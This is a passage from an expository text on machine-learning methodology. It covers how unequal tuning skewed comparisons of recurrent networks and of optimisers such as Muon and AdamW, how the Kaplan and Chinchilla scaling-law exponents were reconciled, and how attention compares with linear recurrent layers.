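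Noise matters more when experimenters keep the best of many runs. If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve, the best of ten beats the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, and the best of a hundred by about 2.5. A team that runs its new method a hundred times and the baseline once can therefore report an improvement even if the two methods are equally good. Here the best networks scored only about one standard deviation better during tuning than they did on average when rerun, so luck explains little of a 10-point improvement.

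On this evidence, the three researchers treated a gap of 1.0 as statistically robust. It is a sensible rule of thumb, though they did not derive it formally. If 0.4 is the standard deviation of a single run, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of

√(0.4² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.57,

and a gap of 1.0 is about 1.8 times that, slightly short of the 1.96 that a 95% interval requires. The LSTM's lead of 3.9 points over the highway network is far beyond either threshold.

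The LSTM's lead of 1.4 points over the NAS cell is less secure. Melis and colleagues tried the LSTM with one, two and four layers, but the NAS cell with only one on this dataset. With one layer, the LSTM scored 59.5 and the NAS cell 59.7, which is a tie. On Enwik8, where the networks predict characters instead of words, the LSTM and the highway network also tied, and neither matched the best published result for a highway network. Melis and colleagues attribute this to training for only about a tenth as long as the original.

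They thought that the three designs had similar capacity and that most of the apparent differences came from how easily people could train and regularise them, so they did not conclude that the LSTM was a superior invention. They also accepted that their setup might somehow favour LSTMs. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the published ranking, but weaker evidence for the opposite one.

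The tuning method in the 2017 paper also required a lot of computation. The tuning program needed about 1,500 trials for a four-layer LSTM. A plain grid with five values for each of six hyperparameters would take 5⁶ = 15,625 trials (the paper says nearly 8,000, which matches 6⁵ = 7,776). Penn Treebank is tiny, and the paper warns that equally careful tuning would take far more computation in machine translation, where the datasets are much larger.

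### What an optimiser does

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the parameters. Gradient descent is the simplest. By 2025, the usual choice for language models was AdamW, which keeps two running averages for every parameter w: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving out some corrections, each step is

new w = w − η × m/(√v + ε) − ηλw.

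Dividing by √v makes steps roughly the same size for parameters with small gradients as for those with large ones. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and the last term is weight decay, with strength λ.

Newer optimisers treat a layer's parameters as a matrix, or table of numbers, instead of adjusting each number separately. Muon, from 2024, is the best known. It breaks a layer's averaged gradient into independent directions and gives them all about the same strength, which stops a few strong directions from dominating the training. If the gradient has a strength of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon moves the parameters about equally far in both.

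Experimenters had already found unequal tuning in work on optimisers. In *A Large Batch Optimizer Reality Check*, Nado, Shallue and colleagues (2021) examined LARS and LAMB, two optimisers designed for very large *batches*, the groups of training examples over which the program averages the gradient before each step. LARS had become the standard choice in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, and the contest's rules gave entrants little reason to try anything else. They tuned an older method, Nesterov momentum, from scratch. Over 50 runs each, Nesterov momentum and LARS reached the same median accuracy, 75.97%.

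Their experiments also show that one obscure setting can determine which optimiser does better. Training usually starts with a *warm-up*, during which the learning rate rises from zero. LARS beat Nesterov momentum by 75.97% to 75.79% with a straight-line warm-up, but lost by 75.69% to 75.92% with a curved one. They also trained BERT, an early language model, and got better results with Adam, AdamW's predecessor, than with LAMB at batch sizes where LAMB's inventors had written that Adam could not match it. They wrote that a meaningful comparison needs "independent and equally intensive tuning efforts".

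### Eleven optimisers after tuning

By 2025, the inventors of new optimisers commonly reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW. A speedup of 2 means a model reaches the same loss with half as many training tokens. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested eleven optimisers, including AdamW, in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (last revised in October 2026). Their models had 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters and trained on one to eight times the usual amount of data for their size.

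They tuned one hyperparameter at a time while holding the others fixed. They kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and cycled through the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold. They did this thoroughly in six settings with the smaller models. In six more, they retuned only the hyperparameters whose best value had changed with scale. For the 1.2-billion-parameter models, they fitted formulas to these results and used them to predict good settings.

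To turn a difference in loss into a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results for each model size,

loss = αD⁻ᴮ + β,

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. They then solved for the number of tokens with which AdamW would match the rival's loss, and divided this by the number the rival had used.

No speedup exceeded 1.4 in the main experiments, which used models of up to half a billion parameters. Muon and the other matrix methods were fastest, typically at about 1.3. But at 1.2 billion parameters with eight times the usual data, the speedup was only about 1.1. At that scale, the AdamW model averaged 67.2% on ten standard benchmarks and the Muon model 67.0%, so Muon's lower loss brought no visible benefit on them.

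Much of the difference from earlier claims came from how the baseline, AdamW, was tuned. Many researchers had taken its settings from the published recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. The inventors of Soap, another matrix method, had tuned AdamW separately, and their claimed speedup of 1.4 times was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

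An invented example shows how a poorly tuned baseline inflates a claimed speedup. Suppose that AdamW needs 20 billion tokens to reach some loss with poor settings and 10 billion with good settings, while a new method needs 9.1 billion. The inventors compare their method with the poorly tuned AdamW and report a speedup of 20/9.1 ≈ 2.2. This is the product of a factor of 10/9.1 ≈ 1.1 from the new method and a factor of 20/10 = 2 that anyone could get by tuning AdamW.

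Giving two optimisers identical settings does not make the comparison fair. The best weight decay in these experiments was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so any shared value would disadvantage at least one of them. Small tuning errors could also reverse the ranking. On a model with 520 million parameters, doubling the learning rate of the optimiser Soap from its best value eliminated its advantage over another optimiser, Mars.

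Comparing optimisers before training ends can give the wrong ranking, even when each is well tuned. Training programs normally reduce the learning rate towards the end, and the loss then falls at different speeds for different optimisers. Wen and colleagues saw loss curves cross more than once during this phase, so they recommend comparing models only at the end of their planned training.

### Why two careful studies disagreed about Muon

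In the same month, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) reported another large comparison in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. Like the Stanford group, they had set out to correct unfair comparisons, but they got a different ranking. Two refinements of AdamW, AdEMAMix and MARS, came out well ahead on their largest standard models, which had 720 million parameters. The Stanford experiments had put Muon ahead of MARS.

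Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size is the main cause. Semenov and colleagues did most of their tuning on small models with batches of about 16,000 to 130,000 tokens, while the Stanford batches had at least 400,000. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and AdEMAMix and MARS both work partly by smoothing out noise. Larger batches leave less noise to remove, so matrix methods become more competitive. The groups had different hardware, which may be why they chose different batch sizes.

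This explanation fits AdEMAMix better than MARS. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did poorly with their smallest batches and improved greatly as batches grew, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. Even with batches of a million tokens, MARS and AdEMAMix led on their 720-million-parameter models. Wen and colleagues point to learning rates to explain that result. They had swept learning rates more widely on models of a similar size and found best values of 0.004 to 0.008, whereas Semenov and colleagues had used 0.001 to 0.002, partly carried over from smaller models. Testing both ranges at both batch sizes could separate the two explanations.

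The name "Muon" also covers more than one method, and the versions perform very differently. The original applies no weight decay to the network's main matrices, and Semenov and colleagues found that it got worse as models grew. A later version with weight decay was much better and did consistently well, though it was not the best optimiser at 720 million parameters.

Equal tuning therefore makes a comparison fair under particular conditions, such as a batch size or length of training, but the winner may change under other conditions. In the Stanford results, too, Soap overtook Muon on models trained on 16 times the usual amount of data.

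### Does the advantage shrink as models grow?

Wen and colleagues extended the trend in their results and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the usual amount of data. A developer planning a large model would care more about this prediction than about the exact speedup on a small one.

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, dispute the trend. They tuned each optimiser carefully on a model with 190 million parameters. They then set the learning rates of larger models using a version of the transfer rules that theorists had derived from infinitely wide networks, and reduced one form of weight decay in proportion to the network's width. Muon's speedup stayed near 1.4 times in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they kept the small model's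 learning rate and weight decay for the larger models, the speedup quickly vanished.

Unequal tuning can therefore hurt a new method in a comparison as well as help it. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter AdamW model against a full round of tuning, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the predictions were worse for Muon, part of its decline came from the settings. Qiu and colleagues also found that the transfer rules worked poorly for some optimisers at realistic widths and needed further corrections.

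Small errors in loss matter so much because loss falls very slowly as computation grows. If loss is proportional to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where C is the amount of computation, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change in computation of about 0.02/0.05 = 40%. A slightly wrong learning rate can therefore erase or create most of a claimed speedup.

In a follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) again measured a gain of about 10% over AdamW for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. When they replaced weight decay with a rule that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed, the gain rose to between 20 and 30%. *Puro-2B* (2026) offers some outside support, with a speedup of 1.19 over a tuned Muon baseline on models of 0.17 to 1.7 billion parameters. The follow-up also compared the modified Muon with AdamW at 8 billion parameters, where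 Muon reached a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so this larger test lacks the control that made their first study persuasive.

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA have gone much further in size. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, of which about 8 billion are active for any one token, on 1 to 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW, and its advantage was clearest with very large batches. These results count against the prediction that Muon's benefit would disappear by 7 billion parameters, though the architecture and batch sizes were also different. The scores on downstream tasks for the largest model were mixed:

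| Test | Muon, double-sized batches | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| Programming, average | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics, average | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Common-sense reasoning, average | 83.3 | 82.7 |

The NVIDIA team did not tune each optimiser separately at this size. They set Muon's learning rates from AdamW's by matching the typical size of the parameter updates, and adjusted them for larger batches with a square-root rule. Their finding that AdamW deteriorates at very large batch sizes resembles the old claim about Adam and LAMB, which did not hold up when the optimisers were tuned separately. The matching rule may also have made Muon perform worse, since Qiu and colleagues consider that way of scaling it incorrect. So it is hard to say how much a full search would change the result, or in which direction.

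Developers have adopted Muon without an agreed figure for its efficiency. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Chinese companies behind GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 trained those models with Muon. The guide also repeats the claim that Muon is about twice as efficient as AdamW.

### What fair comparisons cost

Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models using about 30,000 hours of GPU time, which would cost $60,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Suppose a developer plans a $50 million training run with AdamW. Switching to an optimiser that is really 1.1 times as fast would save about $4.5 million. But if the developer believes it is twice as fast and cuts the budget to $25 million, the run will be worth only $27.5 million of AdamW training, a little over half of what the developer expected. The controls cost far less than this $22.5 million shortfall.

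But the people who would have to pay for the controls are often not the ones who would benefit. A small research group that spends its budget on tuning AdamW will probably have a smaller speedup to publish. A false claim mainly harms developers who adopt the method and other researchers who build on it. Melis and colleagues made a similar point in 2017, that a faulty conclusion does more harm when more people are working in parallel.

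Controls can sometimes take very little compute. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) used a single GPU to test a modification of Muon that weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. The modification seemed to give a speedup of 1.52 when both versions used the same settings, but the speedup was 1.03 after tuning both. The remaining speedup was probably real, because the modified version won each of the four comparisons in which both versions used the same seed. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for benchmark questions.

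But the networks in Xin's main experiments had only 2 to 15 million active parameters. The share of the original advantage that remained after tuning rose from about 10% at the smallest size to 21% at the largest, though the two larger sizes had only one seed per setting. Small experiments like these can expose a grossly inflated claim, but they provide much less evidence about whether a 3% gain would grow or vanish in a model a thousand times larger.

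Even the meaning of equal tuning is open to argument. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 candidate settings each for AdamW and Muon, then compared the best setting for each over five matched seeds. On language models with 18 and 34 million parameters, Muon reached a lower test loss in all ten pairs of runs that used equal data. But each Muon step took much longer, so at equal training time AdamW's average loss was 3 to 7% lower. They used one GPU and a basic implementation of Muon, and faster software could reverse the equal-time result.

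The results also depended on how many candidates an experimenter could try. With one candidate chosen at random, the average loss during training would be about 14% worse than the best available for Muon and 8% worse for AdamW, averaged over language and image tasks. With ten candidates, both figures fell below 1%. Laboratories that can run many trials might therefore reasonably choose a different optimiser from those that can run only one.

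Developers of very large models can rarely afford many trials, so they have to rely on what they learn from smaller ones.

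## Scaling laws: how large a model should be for a given budget

A developer who can afford only one large training run has to choose the model's size in advance. The usual method is to train many small models, fit a formula to their losses and extend the formula to the planned budget. OpenAI researchers published an influential formula of this kind in January 2020, and over the next two years several companies trained very large models on relatively little text. In March 2022, DeepMind researchers concluded that their own largest model should have been about a quarter as large. Part of the error came from poor tuning, which had also distorted comparisons between optimisers.

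### Dividing a fixed amount of computation

For each token of training text, a computer does about two arithmetic operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out the gradient. A model with N parameters that trains on D tokens therefore needs roughly

C = 6ND

operations, where C stands for compute. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 3 × 10²³.

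For a given C, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. A very small model cannot capture much of what the text contains, while a very large one sees too little text to set its parameters well. The lowest loss is somewhere in between. To find it, experimenters train models of several sizes with the same compute and plot the final loss against size, which gives a valley-shaped curve. They repeat this for several budgets and fit a power law to the lowest points:

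N* = kCᵃ

Here N* is the best size, and k and a are constants. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope a. Since D = C/(6N), the best number of tokens grows in proportion to C¹⁻ᵃ. An exponent a of 0.5 means that size and data should grow at the same rate, and a higher one means that size should grow faster than data. The table compares three reported exponents.

| Exponent a | Growth in size for 10 times the compute | Growth in tokens for 10 times the compute | Growth in size for 1,000 times the compute |
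|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 7.6 times | 1.3 times | 437 times |
| 0.73 | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 155 times |
| 0.50 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |

If two developers scale up the same small model, one using an exponent of 0.73 and the other 0.5, the first developer's model will be 1.7 times as large as the second's after a tenfold increase in compute, and almost five times as large after a thousandfold increase. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that uncertainty about an exponent matters more the further a forecast goes beyond the pilot runs.

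### OpenAI's rule and the models that followed

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) reported on transformers ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Most runs used batches of about half a million tokens and a learning-rate schedule planned for 250,000 steps.

Their raw measurements gave an exponent of 0.88. They knew that such large batches wasted compute, especially in small models, so they estimated how much compute each run would have needed with much smaller batches:

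C_min = C/(1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size, and B_crit is the size beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns. B_crit rises as the loss falls. With the paper's fitted values, the correction divides compute by about 14 for a model with a loss of 6, but only by about 1.5 at a loss of 3. It therefore stretches the compute axis mostly at the low end, which makes the fitted line less steep, with an adjusted exponent of 0.73.

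"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) suggested that "big models may be more important than big data." It concluded that developers should put most of any additional compute into larger models and stop training well before the loss levels off.

The rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, according to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. The table lists four of these models, with DeepMind's later Chinchilla for comparison.

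| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

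None of these developers seems to have applied the formula exactly. They went in the direction it indicated, but not as far. For Gopher's budget, the formula gives about 800 billion parameters and only 120 billion tokens. The unadjusted version, with an exponent of 0.88, gives almost 4 trillion parameters.

GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the 2020 experiments. Kaplan and colleagues had acknowledged the risk of extrapolating. They wrote in an appendix that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and that without one "it's difficult to determine in what circumstances they can be trusted". They also said that they might have failed to tune some important setting and had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

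### Chinchilla against Gopher

At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any model had reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fitting the valleys gave 0.49. For the third estimate, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

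L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. The other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data. B, which earlier stood for batch size, is a constant here. Minimising L for a fixed value of 6ND gives a = β/(α + β), which came to 0.46.

The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Putting in the sizes and token counts of the two DeepMind models shows what was wrong with Gopher:

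| Model | Penalty for limited size | Penalty for limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little training text. Making it even larger could have removed at most 0.05.

To test the prediction, the DeepMind team trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the knowledge test MMLU, against 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3, and beat Gopher on 51 of the test's 57 subjects. On 62 varied BIG-bench tasks, it averaged 65.1% against Gopher's 54.4% and did worse on only four. It also outscored the much larger Megatron-Turing model at predicting the last word of a passage, by 77.4% to 76.6%. Chinchilla also took much less compute to run than Gopher because it was a quarter of the size.

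The comparison between Chinchilla and Gopher was not fully controlled, because DeepMind had also replaced the optimiser Adam with AdamW, stored the parameters more precisely during training, and changed the tokenizer and the mixture of texts. In a test on a model with 680 million parameters, the new optimiser and extra precision alone clearly improved the model. Some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher therefore did not come from the difference in size. DeepMind also had only one large training run of each kind.

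A smaller experiment in the same paper is better controlled. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, the OpenAI rule gave a best size of 4.7 billion parameters and the DeepMind rule 2.9 billion. The team trained two models, one close to each size, with the same batch size, learning rate and ratio of depth to width. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. Each run used less than 0.2% of Gopher's compute, so a company planning a model like Gopher could easily have run this test beforehand.

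Hoffmann and colleagues' third estimate has not held up as well as the other two. They gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for its exponent, which is extremely narrow for a few hundred training runs. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed part of the data and disputed the reported intervals. They refitted the constants and got an exponent of 0.51, which is closer to the other two estimates.

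### Tracing the error

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the learning-rate schedule explained why the OpenAI exponent was too high. The loss usually falls as the learning rate decays, but Kaplan and colleagues had set this decay for very long runs and measured losses early in training, when the learning rate was still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a badly matched schedule raises the loss, but did not test whether it changes the exponent.

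Porian and colleagues did. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and first imitated the OpenAI set-up closely enough to get a similar exponent. They then corrected one suspected fault after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a large collection of web pages:

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the OpenAI experiments | 0.835 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.706 |
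| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuned optimiser settings, without decay | 0.497 |

The last layer of a language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this layer contains a large share of a small model's parameters. Porian and colleagues' smallest model had 5.2 million parameters with the layer and only 0.3 million without it, while leaving it out reduced the largest model's count by only 8%. The largest model was 174 times the size of the smallest with the layer included, but 2,500 times by OpenAI's counting method, which leaves it out.

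A simplified calculation shows the effect on the exponent. Suppose that the best number of tokens grows exactly in step with true size, so that both rise 174 times and compute rises 174² ≈ 30,000 times. The exponent is then 0.5. Someone who ignores the last layer would see size grow 2,500 times and compute 2,500 × 174 = 435,000 times, and would calculate

a = ln 2,500/ln 435,000 ≈ 0.60.

The warm-up caused a different problem, because the learning rate rose from zero over the first 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 10 million parameters should train on about 200 million tokens, so it would stop long before its learning rate had finished rising. With a small budget, the best choice was therefore an unusually small model that could process enough text to get past the warm-up. This lowered the low end of the line and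 hardly affected the high end, so the line became steeper. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warm-up tokens equal to the number of parameters.

They then tested Hoffmann and colleagues' explanation by giving every run its own decay schedule. The exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571, which left most of the remaining gap to 0.5.

The last correction was to the optimiser settings. With batches of half a million tokens, a run of 200 million tokens has fewer than 400 steps, which is too few to train a model well. Small models needed much smaller batches and higher learning rates. Small batches give noisier gradients, so AdamW had to average the squared gradients over more steps. Porian and colleagues searched for good values on models of up to 108 million parameters, checked them at 220 million, and fitted formulas to choose the settings for larger models. With these settings,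 the exponent was 0.497, and the predicted best size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

These last runs used a constant learning rate after the warm-up, so learning-rate decay was not essential for getting an exponent of 0.5, although it had been the accepted explanation. Decay still matters for quality, since runs with it reached clearly lower losses. Hoffmann and colleagues had written about the learning-rate "schedule", which can include the warm-up. On that reading they were partly right, but their evidence concerned decay, and later researchers took them to mean decay. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still gives an older explanation, attributing the OpenAI result to extrapolation from the early part of training.

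The order of the corrections may change each one's apparent effect, but Porian and colleagues provide a partial check. When they tuned the optimiser but kept the old warm-up and the old way of counting, the exponent was 0.717. Tuning therefore lowered it by 0.12 when it came first and by 0.11 when it came after the other two corrections. The 0.717 is close to the 0.73 that Kaplan and colleagues reached by adjusting for batch size, so their adjustment seems to have dealt with the tuning problem reasonably well, leaving the last layer and the warm-up as the main sources of error.

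The search for good settings used 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio associated with Chinchilla, so it may have biased the experiment in favour of models near that ratio. Porian and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter much, because the original settings had put short runs at a greater disadvantage than long ones. The settings found by the search also gave an exponent of 0.518 on a second collection of text, which the search had not used.

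### The same answer from algebra

Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT worked on the same puzzle at the same time in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), taking most of their evidence from the two original papers. They assumed that DeepMind's formula for the loss was correct and asked what the OpenAI group would have found if it had used its own methods to measure models that followed that formula.

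They first needed to relate the total number of parameters to the number without the vocabulary. If a network's depth grows in proportion to its width, the main part grows as the cube of the width, while the vocabulary part grows only in proportion to the width. This gives

N_total = N + ωN^(1/3),

where N is the count without the vocabulary and ω is a constant. The extra term is negligible for large models, but for a model with about 10 million other parameters it accounts for half the total. Pearce and Song put this relation into the DeepMind formula and simulated 20 models over the OpenAI size range. The exponent for the simulated models was 0.74 with the original DeepMind constants and 0.78 with the refitted ones. A true exponent of about 0.5 can therefore look like one of about 0.75 if the experimenter counts parameters differently and uses small models.

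They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary parameters. Giving each run its own decay schedule changed the exponent by only 0.03, in the opposite direction from what Hoffmann and colleagues had expected. Using a single learning rate for all five sizes, instead of the best one for each, raised the exponent from 0.49 to 0.58.

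This result is only partly independent evidence for 0.5, because the main argument starts from the DeepMind formula. Both teams blame the way of counting and reject decay as the main cause, but Pearce and Song blame the counting for almost all of the discrepancy and did not notice the warm-up problem. They were explaining the adjusted exponent of 0.73, whereas Porian and colleagues began by reproducing the raw exponent of 0.88, which left more to explain.

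Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated the sizes of 50 of the DeepMind paper's models from their published dimensions. The sizes given by a standard formula differed from the reported sizes in every case, by up to 15.2%. But the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whichever sizes they used.

They then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every model's parameter count by the same factor changed the best ratio but not its trend as compute grew. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters from every count did change the trend, because a fixed number is a larger share of a smaller model. Leaving out the last layer is roughly this second kind of error, so it distorted the exponent, whereas a uniform error of 15% would not have.

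### What the wrong exponent cost

The DeepMind formula that corrected the mistake also gives a rough estimate of how much compute Gopher wasted. To reach Gopher's predicted loss, a model with the right balance of parameters and training data would have needed about a quarter of the compute under the original constants, or about half under the refitted ones. Gopher therefore used roughly two to four times as much compute as necessary, depending on which constants are right.

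Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, calculated that following the OpenAI rule exactly would take about 3.7 times as much compute as needed at 2023 compute levels, and that this factor grows with scale. They assume that the DeepMind formula is true, and warn that for many models nobody knows which rule the developers used.

The oversized models also cost more to run for as long as people used them.

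Small experiments were unlikely to expose the mistake by accident, because loss changes little when a model is close to the best size. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. At 10²¹ operations, the model sizes recommended by the two rules differed by a factor of only 1.6. The wrong rule therefore did little harm in small tests but much more at the larger sizes where researchers used it.

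The quality of the fit did not reveal the flaw either. When Porian and colleagues imitated the flawed set-up, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The corrected experiment scored slightly lower, at 0.997. The 95% interval around the flawed exponent ran from 0.82 to 0.85, far from 0.5. The interval accounts for noise in the measurements but not for a warm-up that is too long for every small model. I think the most useful lesson of the case is that a flawed experiment can produce a close fit. This is easy to forget, because a straight line over several orders of magnitude looks so much like a law of nature.

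Researchers did not need a general theory of deep learning to find the faults. Porian and colleagues found them with controlled experiments, and Pearce and Song found one with algebra that the OpenAI group could have done in 2020. All the experiments in Porian and colleagues' paper took about 22,300 GPU hours, which would cost about $45,000 at $2 an hour and is about half of one percent of Gopher's compute. Theorists have since derived an exponent of 0.5 for some simplified models. An earlier derivation might have led developers to question the value of 0.73 sooner, but they would still have had to test whether the simplified models resembled real ones.

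### Choosing a size when running the model also costs money

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute. A company with many users also has to pay for running the model, which takes about 2N operations for each token that the model reads or writes. If users process T tokens over the model's lifetime, the total is roughly

6ND + 2NT.

The second term favours a smaller model trained on more text. With the refitted constants, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss if trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens, or just over 100 per parameter. Training would take 30% more compute, but each token in use would take half as much. After about 2.5 trillion tokens in use, the compute saved would equal the extra compute used in training. A service with 100 million conversations a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would reach that point in less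 than a month.

Developers call this *overtraining*, although nothing has gone wrong with the training. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still use the DeepMind rule to plan their largest models. But they often release a family of models, and to make the smaller ones cheaper to run, they train them far beyond the ratio of 20.

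Roberts and colleagues argue for going further when a model can try a problem many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with 1 billion parameters can make 70 attempts with the compute that a model with 70 billion uses for one. If the small model solves a problem 5% of the time, it has about a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 70 attempts.

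They fitted formulas for size, data and number of attempts to 106 models, many of them from Porian and colleagues' experiments. On eight sets of simple tasks, the best models for a given total budget were much smaller than the DeepMind rule suggests, and had trained on far more tokens per parameter. The team then heavily overtrained some models, and these did better than models of the usual proportions, as the formulas had predicted.

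But all their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and they extrapolated to training budgets larger than Gopher's, at least as far as the extrapolation that went wrong in 2020. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. That is reasonable for a computer program that the user can test automatically, but a patient who receives 70 different answers about a symptom can't easily tell which one is right.

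Some developers now build models that use only part of the network for each token, as NVIDIA did for its experiments with Muon. The computation per token depends mainly on the number of active parameters, but the total number still affects how much the model can learn. Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from models that use every parameter for every token, so it may not apply to these designs.

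## The commitment to the transformer architecture

The scaling experiments of 2020 and 2022 were mainly on transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced for machine translation in 2017. Melis and colleagues were retuning recurrent networks that same year. Within a few years nearly every large language model was a transformer, and software developers and chip makers had adapted to it. Reversing this commitment would be expensive, so it matters whether good evidence supported it and whether it still does.

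### Looking back or keeping a running state

An LSTM's memory has a fixed size, so anything it needs on the tenth page from the first has to survive every update in between. A transformer instead keeps a record of every earlier token and consults it directly. For each token, a layer computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. It compares the current query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. Leaving out a scaling factor, the weight for token j is

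wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ)/Σ exp(q·kᵢ).

The layer's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. This operation is *attention*. If a story includes a sentence about Anna having the key and a question about the key comes 5,000 tokens later, the layer can put most of the weight on that sentence.

A text of n tokens requires about n²/2 comparisons, so a text 100 times as long requires 10,000 times as many. An LSTM does the same amount of work for every token, so the longer text takes it only 100 times as much work. The transformer also has to store the keys and values. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the memory that one layer needs for a text of 32,000 tokens. The last column extends these figures to a text four times as long.

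| Type of layer | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 512 MB | 2,048 MB |
| Full attention with shared keys and values | 128 MB | 512 MB |
| Attention to the last 4,096 tokens only | 16 MB | 16 MB |
| Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent layer | 1 MB | 1 MB |

During training, however, the transformer had a great practical advantage because it could process all the tokens of a text at once, which suits graphics processors (GPUs) well. An LSTM has to finish token 499 before it can begin token 500, because each update depends on the previous one.

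Researchers have since found recurrent layers that train in parallel too. *Linear attention* replaces the exponential with a product, φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some chosen function. The sum over earlier tokens then has a second form:

Σ (φ(q)·φ(kⱼ)) vⱼ = (Σ vⱼφ(kⱼ)ᵀ) φ(q)

The bracket on the right does not contain the query, so the layer can keep the bracket's value as a running total and discard the individual tokens. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows formally that if the lists have d numbers, linear attention is a recurrent network with a state of d² + d numbers, however long the text. Gated DeltaNet refines this idea, and state-space models such as Mamba also update a fixed-size state in simple linear steps.

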